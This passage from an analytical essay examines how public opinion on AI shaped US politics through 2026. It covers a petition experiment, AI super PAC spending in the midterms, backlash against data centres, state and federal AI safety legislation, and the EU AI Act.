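The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want action from politicians but no more likely to act themselves. The balanced statement also increased demand for political action, but it made people less likely to act themselves. Someone who has just heard that AI could turn out well or badly may reasonably think the government should look into it, but be less sure which petition to sign.

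At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link to their chosen petition on Change.org. Across all groups, almost 43% had said they intended to sign, but only around 3% of the sample did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Some of the people who didn't sign were sincere. Signing meant leaving an anonymous survey and putting their names to a public petition, and the polling company wouldn't let the researchers offer the link when people promised to sign. Battiston and colleagues point out that 3% of the American population would amount to 6.8 million signatures. A real campaign would struggle to get that many because it can't have every adult spend several minutes thinking about AI and then show them the petition.

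The effects on opinion didn't last either. When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in the policies they wanted. About half said they had taken or would take political action on the subject, but mostly by talking about it with family, friends and colleagues.

### Why AI hadn't divided voters

Battiston and colleagues studied why AI had not split voters into hostile camps as immigration and trade have. In their experiment, political statements tended to weaken people's existing views instead of strengthening them. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised worry about jobs mostly among optimists. People who still wanted to sign a petition after reading the optimistic or balanced statement were more likely to choose the balanced petition.

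A party looking for an issue to motivate its own supporters would gain little from alarm about AI. It would also have trouble deciding whom to appeal to, since nobody knows which workers will win or lose. A left-wing party would have no particular reason to use the pessimistic statement to build support for redistribution, because all three statements raised that support by a similar amount.

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, slightly overstates the results. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, and a campaigner for stricter rules would use neither. The statements also came from an unnamed politician with no party. Voters often take sides on an unfamiliar subject only after their own party's leaders do, and an experiment without parties can't reproduce that.

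By 2026 some partisan division over AI had appeared, but less than on other issues. In the Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas in the question, though party loyalty colours answers to any question that names Trump. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Many people may therefore see no reason to choose a party because of AI.

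### Quiet politics

Public inattention can affect policy more than a lack of public support. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He argued that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted because few voters followed the subject. Politicians depended on business for expertise, and lobbyists could shape the details unnoticed. That advantage shrinks when voters begin to care about an issue, because a politician who sides with business may lose her seat.

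Suppose 86% of voters support a safety standard but only 2% would change their vote over it. A legislator who quietly weakens the standard risks losing at most 2% of the vote, and might gain a donor who helps her win more votes than she loses. If support stayed at 86% but 10% of voters would change their vote, the same decision could end her career.

Culpepper's argument therefore implies that AI companies will mostly get their way on technical safety rules but not on issues voters notice. AI is an imperfect test of this argument because the managers he studied mostly wanted the same thing, whereas AI companies and their investors paid for both sides of the 2026 campaign.

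### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI was not among voters' main concerns in the midterms. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked highest in Gallup's polling. In early summer, The Argument found that 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and nothing in the later results suggests that the summer's incidents made it a leading one.

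AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

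Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Because voters who wanted stricter rules could choose either man, the result is very weak evidence of whether AI safety wins or loses votes.

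In the general election, Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race also failed. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost, including those whose backers wanted stricter regulation. These losses are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Democrats won control of Congress that night and many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway.

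News reports also combined AI's losses with those of cryptocurrency companies, so the record they describe is mostly crypto's. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. A longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), puts crypto's share of the $250 million at $170 million. Crypto's most expensive defeat, in Ohio's Senate race, cost $64 million.

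The AI networks' choice of races may be more revealing than their number of wins. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal spending records and found that the networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries. Shortly before the general election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

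Money spent in a safe seat rarely changes who wins, but it can earn the gratitude of someone who will help write the rules. If the industry retreated to safe seats for this reason, it acted as Culpepper would expect of a business that has lost the public argument. A less cynical explanation is that competitive races are expensive and were going badly for Republicans. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

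### Data centres and the voters who noticed them

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, became the part of the AI industry that voters noticed. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the American public was evenly split on them in September 2025. In Annenberg's survey the following winter and spring, 49% opposed building new ones in their area and 21% supported it. Just before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited a poll in which 72% opposed one in their community. The polls asked different questions, so they show that opposition grew but not exactly by how much.

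Candidates were already using the issue in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Abigail Spanberger became governor of Virginia after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" towards the electricity grid. In Georgia, two Democrats unseated Republicans on the commission that sets electricity prices after one of them complained that technology companies were getting better deals than residents.

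By summer 2026, candidates from both parties were campaigning against data centres. Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, spent more than $2 million on an advertisement that promised to protect the state from data centres that raise electricity bills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His Democratic opponent's advertisement said people didn't want crime or data centres in their neighbourhoods. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee blamed the industry and said campaigns couldn't fix the industry's "toxic brand", in a letter quoted in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

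On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed building one in their community, but Republicans still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

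It is less clear whether this changed who won. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats, and CBS News notes that most opponents of data centres voted for them. That could be true even if the issue changed no votes. Suppose 100 voters split evenly between the parties for unrelated reasons, and 40 of the 50 Democratic voters and 30 of the 50 Republican voters oppose data centres. Then 40 of the 70 opponents, or 57%, vote Democratic. The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters wanted, because people could reject a data centre without rejecting their party.

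Unlike catastrophic AI risk, a data centre is something people can see, and they can compare this year's electricity bill with last year's. A particular council or governor can also block construction on a given site, so people who feel helpless about superintelligence may still feel able to stop a data centre.

Opposition to data centres could still reduce catastrophic risk by accident if it left companies with less computing power for training new models. But companies could build in another state or country instead. A town that objects to noise and higher bills may also be satisfied with a quieter building whose owner pays for its electricity, and neither moving a data centre nor changing it in these ways would make an AI system easier to control.

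### How governments have responded

California and New York have passed the best-known American state laws on catastrophic AI risk. California's legislature first passed a stricter bill in 2024, which would have made developers test their most powerful models and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. Polls, some commissioned by the bill's supporters, had found majorities in favour, but most large AI companies opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

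California's experience fits the theory of quiet politics well. The first bill failed against industry opposition despite public support, and the version that became law required less of companies. But the theory doesn't easily explain why California passed a law at all, since few voters would have noticed if Newsom had dropped the subject.

Companies that dislike having different rules in each state want federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws. In 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it after objections from governors and state attorneys general of both parties and from child-safety groups. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leading the Future was still campaigning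 for a single set of national rules at the midterms.

That 99–1 vote is hard to explain if legislators care only about issues that already decide elections. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist Douglas Arnold suggested that legislators also consider opinions voters don't yet hold but could form if an opponent or a disaster drew their attention to a vote. A senator who voted to block state rules on AI might hear nothing about it for a year, then face an advertisement about a child harmed by a chatbot. If Arnold is right, people who rarely think about AI can still influence policy, because politicians fear how they would react if they started paying attention.

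The boldest federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw both AI that surpasses humans and systems with certain traits that could lead to such AI, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for AI. According to the magazine Reason, Casar later described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The full bill hadn't become law by early December. It would restrict AI considerably more than the slower development most Americans say they want, although some of the 30% who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop until safety can be evaluated would presumably support it.

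Europe started earlier and went further. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. In 2023, the European Parliament pushed for rules on general-purpose AI models. That November, the French, German and Italian governments argued that developers of such models should mostly regulate themselves, partly to protect European start-ups. The final law, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its code of practice lists loss of control as one of them.

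European officials wrote one of the world's most extensive AI laws with little pressure from voters. No election was decided on the issue, and three governments with industries to protect tried to weaken a part of the law that few voters had heard of. Battiston and colleagues found that AI did not feature prominently in the platforms of European or American parties, even though nearly two-thirds of their control group wanted politicians to intervene.

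### What voters can take credit for

The evidence that the public influences politicians is strongest on data centres, because politicians changed course after hearing from voters. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reports that William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, hadn't planned to campaign on the subject. He took it up because voters kept mentioning it and companies had proposed four data centres in the district since he declared his candidacy. He won his primary against two more moderate Democrats. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes candidates in both parties abandoning projects that their own leaders had spent years trying to attract. Politicians who had wanted the investment would have had little reason to abandon it without public pressure.

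New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on AI data centres, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. Hochul signed both the moratorium and the RAISE Act, but public opinion probably contributed much more to the moratorium. Bores and his colleagues wrote the RAISE Act, and legislators approved it in June 2025, before most of the rise in hostility to AI that Quinnipiac recorded between April 2025 and March 2026. Researchers who feared a catastrophe had already argued for such rules for years.

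Public opinion may still have helped the safety laws by making them less politically risky to support. A governor who signs a bill that most voters like, and few feel strongly about, risks annoying only the companies it regulates. This influence is weaker than what voters had over data centres, because it doesn't force politicians to act unless they already want to. They can also accept the industry's changes to the text, as long as the law keeps its name.

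The Sanders–Casar bill is harder to classify. Sanders has attacked large corporations throughout his career and might have proposed it regardless of the polls. But he and Casar introduced it when public concern was high, after the summer's incidents and the company leaders' calls for a slowdown. Any of these could have affected the timing. The next Congress could provide better evidence if members who have shown no interest in AI safety start to support such bills and say, as Lawrence did about data centres, that their voters kept raising the issue.
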